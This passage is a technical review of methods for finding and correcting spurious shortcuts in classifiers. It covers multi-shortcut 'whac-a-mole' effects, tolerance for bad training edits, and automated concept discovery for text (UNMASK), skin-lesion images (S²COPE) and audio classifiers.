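People can describe only what they notice, and some of Clarify's participants noticed only large objects. Nobody comparing the model's right and wrong answers would see the almost invisible pattern that Dreyer and colleagues added to pictures of skin lesions. The metal token in the chest X-rays is visible, but the misleading information is in its exact position, so a user might see a token in every image and conclude that it can't explain the errors.

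Even a visible feature can be hard to describe at the right level of detail. For Waterbirds, participants tried phrases such as "bird", "eyes", "blue", "length of leg" and "been generated by ai". One participant said they had to chain descriptions to get a good score, and wasn't sure how much detail was allowed. Lee and colleagues also received feedback as general as "the model is wrong". The error score gives users some protection, but one participant's highest-scoring phrase was about motion blur.

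### Several shortcuts at once

Correct feedback can also make a model worse on some pictures if the model relies on a second spurious feature. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2022) found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. The paper introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car.

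Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a simple linear model. The features are independent once the label is known, and training gives each one a weight that depends on its odds of matching the label. A feature that matches in 80% of cases has odds of 4 to 1. The model classifies a picture correctly if the product of the odds for the features that point to the right class is larger than the product for those that point to the wrong one.

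Suppose the car matches the label in 80% of cases (odds of 4), the background in 98% (odds of 49) and the nearby object in 90% (odds of 9). In the table, the car always points to the right class, and a corrected feature no longer affects the prediction.

| Picture | No correction | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing misleads | 4 × 49 × 9 = 1,764 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 4 |
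| Background misleads | 4 × 9 / 49 = 0.73 | 36 | 4 |
| Object misleads | 4 × 49 / 9 = 21.8 | 4 / 9 = 0.44 | 4 |
| Both mislead | 4 / (49 × 9) = 0.009 | 0.44 | 4 |

In this version of Alavi's model, correcting the weight on the background leaves the weight on the object unchanged. The model then gets pictures with a misleading background right, but it starts getting pictures with a misleading object wrong. It had classified that second group correctly only because the background outweighed the object, and after the correction the background no longer does.

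The worst group, in which both features mislead, also moves closer to 1. Alavi proves that correcting more features never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, and that a developer can stop once the odds of the core feature exceed the product of the odds of the uncorrected features. Here, leaving the object uncorrected would be safe if it matched the label in fewer than 80% of cases.

In simulations of the linear model, accuracy rose or fell as predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons, which mainly confirms the algebra. Alavi reports the same pattern for deep networks trained on pictures assembled from separate parts. The harm also depends on how complete the correction is. When Alavi corrected only half of the training examples in the simulations, 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the background kept some of its weight.

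A developer who tests the model only on the pictures with a misleading background would see nothing but improvement. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) says such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for handling several shortcuts at once, says the effects of interactions between shortcuts are unknown. Clarify retrains with only one phrase per class, so dealing with both features in UrbanCars would take several rounds, and the model could be worse on some pictures between rounds.

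### Mistakes in applying the feedback

A program that applies feedback by editing pictures can damage the core feature. If it replaces the background of a waterbird and accidentally turns the bird into a landbird, the picture keeps a label that is now wrong. Developers often use a second program, a *validator*, to reject such edits, but it misses some. Alavi calculates what share δ of bad edits the linear model can tolerate before it fails in some group:

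δ < (p − q) / (2p − 1),

where p is how often the core feature matches the label, and q is the probability that corresponds to the combined odds of the uncorrected features. With p = 0.8 and every spurious feature corrected, q is 0.5, and the limit is 0.3/0.6 = 50%. If one feature that matches the label in 75% of cases remains uncorrected, the limit falls to 0.05/0.6 = 8.3%. An overlooked second shortcut therefore makes errors in correcting the first much more harmful.

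The limit can be even lower when the training data contain no exceptions. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted it, after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance for bad edits. One genuine example that broke the remaining correlation would also have given the core feature some weight again. Alavi recommends that people audit a sample of the accepted edits, which adds to the work of checking.

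### Letting a language model find the pattern

If a program could find the misleading concept as well as apply it, even the 2.7 minutes would be unnecessary. Bias-to-Text and LADDER attempt this for pictures, and CBDebug lets a language model judge which concepts are spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, add a test of whether the model actually relies on the proposed pattern. Their method works on text:

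1. A language model reads training examples without their labels. It proposes patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task, and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false.
2. These programs run on 5,000 examples. A pattern survives if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The classifier must also choose that label too often on examples that have the pattern but a different true label.
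4. GPT-4o removes the pattern from some examples with as few changes as possible, and another language model checks that the correct label is still the same.
5. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than a small threshold, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as one the classifier relies on. The same short program then supplies group labels for retraining.

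On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, ten patterns remained after the second step. The later tests confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of its label were ten times higher when the pattern was present, but neither model relied on it. A correlation in the data is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, which supports the extra step of editing.

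On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, the automatic groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. In a separate experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with human group labels. The patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that people had annotated, but missed "male" and "female". Much simpler word statistics, passed through the same filter, reached 68.2%, so the language model's proposals added about 3.7 points. With a different retraining method, unfiltered word statistics beat UNMASK by 3.4 points.

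Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right label. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 13%. This uncertainty matters less here than in Alavi's setting, because Ravuru and Srivastava use the edits to test the classifier, not to train it. An audit of training edits would need more than 100 examples to show that the error rate is below a limit such as 8.3%.

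The editing test can show that a classifier relies on a pattern, but not that the pattern is spurious. One of the ten patterns for toxic comments was derogatory language, which is plausibly part of what makes a comment toxic. The classifier relied on it, so the method included it among the patterns for retraining. A person reviewing the list might have removed it. The method did better on film reviews, where it found no shortcuts among opinion words. The editor had to preserve each review's sentiment, so it probably replaced one negative word with another, and the classifier's answer barely changed.

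UNMASK also finds only patterns that a short program can express, so it misses patterns such as a topic or a style of writing. In RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between answers, it did find measurable features of style, including length, formatting and apologetic refusals. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test a reward model on RewardBench2, so these are only known to be correlations in the data. Some may be legitimate, since refusing can be the right response to a dangerous request.

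### Finding concepts in unlabelled pictures

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train a model to describe what distinguishes one picture from others, without using any class labels. The model writes 16 descriptions of each picture x. A version of CLIP then scores each description c by

R(c, x) = log [ exp(t·v_x / τ) / Σ exp(t·v_x′ / τ) ],

where t is the vector of the description, v_x that of the picture, τ a constant, and the sum runs over all the pictures in a batch. A description scores well if it fits its own picture better than it fits the others. Further training then makes the model favour high-scoring descriptions.

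Xiang and colleagues trained the model on wildlife photographs and applied it to 29,967 pictures of skin lesions. Some of the benign lesions appear next to coloured calibration patches, so a classifier can learn that a patch means "benign". The model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker", although nobody had told it about the patches. Xiang and colleagues then used a program to remove the 6,463 training pictures that best matched such concepts, and retrained a simple classifier on the rest.

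To measure the effect, they inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised. With the patch added, the classifier missed 74.9% of these lesions before the filtering and 59.9% after it. One likely reason it still missed so many is that the filter found only 83.4% of the pictures with patches. Given that rate, and that 95.5% of the removed pictures contained a patch, about 1,200 pictures with patches would have remained in the training data.

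The filter also depended on patch labels. The model had produced many groups of concepts, and Xiang and colleagues kept the ten that best predicted which training pictures came from the set with patches. A developer who has these labels can remove all of those pictures directly. Having a person read the concepts and pick out the relevant ones would be a fairer test of the method, but Xiang and colleagues don't report one. The result is also limited evidence about medical images in general, because recognising a coloured sticker takes no medical knowledge.

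Training took 22 hours on eight graphics processors. Labelling all 29,967 pictures by hand would also take 22 hours, at 4.4 minutes per 100. But the trained model can be reused on other data, as its transfer from wildlife to skin lesions shows.

### Naming shortcuts in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested automatic naming on shortcuts they had created themselves. For each of five sounds, they trained one classifier on clips where a second sound was also present, such as applause with laughter, and another on clips without it. Four of the five classifiers trained with a second sound came to depend on it. The one for liquids had an average recall of 84.7% when a woman was speaking in the liquid clips and 57.9% when she wasn't. (This is the average of its recall on liquid clips and on all other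 clips.)

To find out what a classifier was using, researchers silenced short stretches of each audio clip and measured how the classifier's answer changed. Six audio-language models then described the tenth of the clip that mattered most to the answer. A language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a few concepts and kept those that at least three of the six models agreed on.

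This procedure clearly identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds recorded in wind, it gave only "Continuous Sound". It correctly left out clocks for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned to use them. But it also listed "Explosion" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter, because the audio models had misclassified the clapping. Someone who didn't know how the data had been made could mistake this for a shortcut.

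Requiring models to agree is meant to remove such errors, but it can also remove correct answers. One of the six models produced the expected concept in every case, including wind, but the vote removed "wind". Bolaños and colleagues leave the final judgement to a person, who can listen to the clips behind a vague label such as "Continuous Sound" and work out which sound the classifier is responding to.
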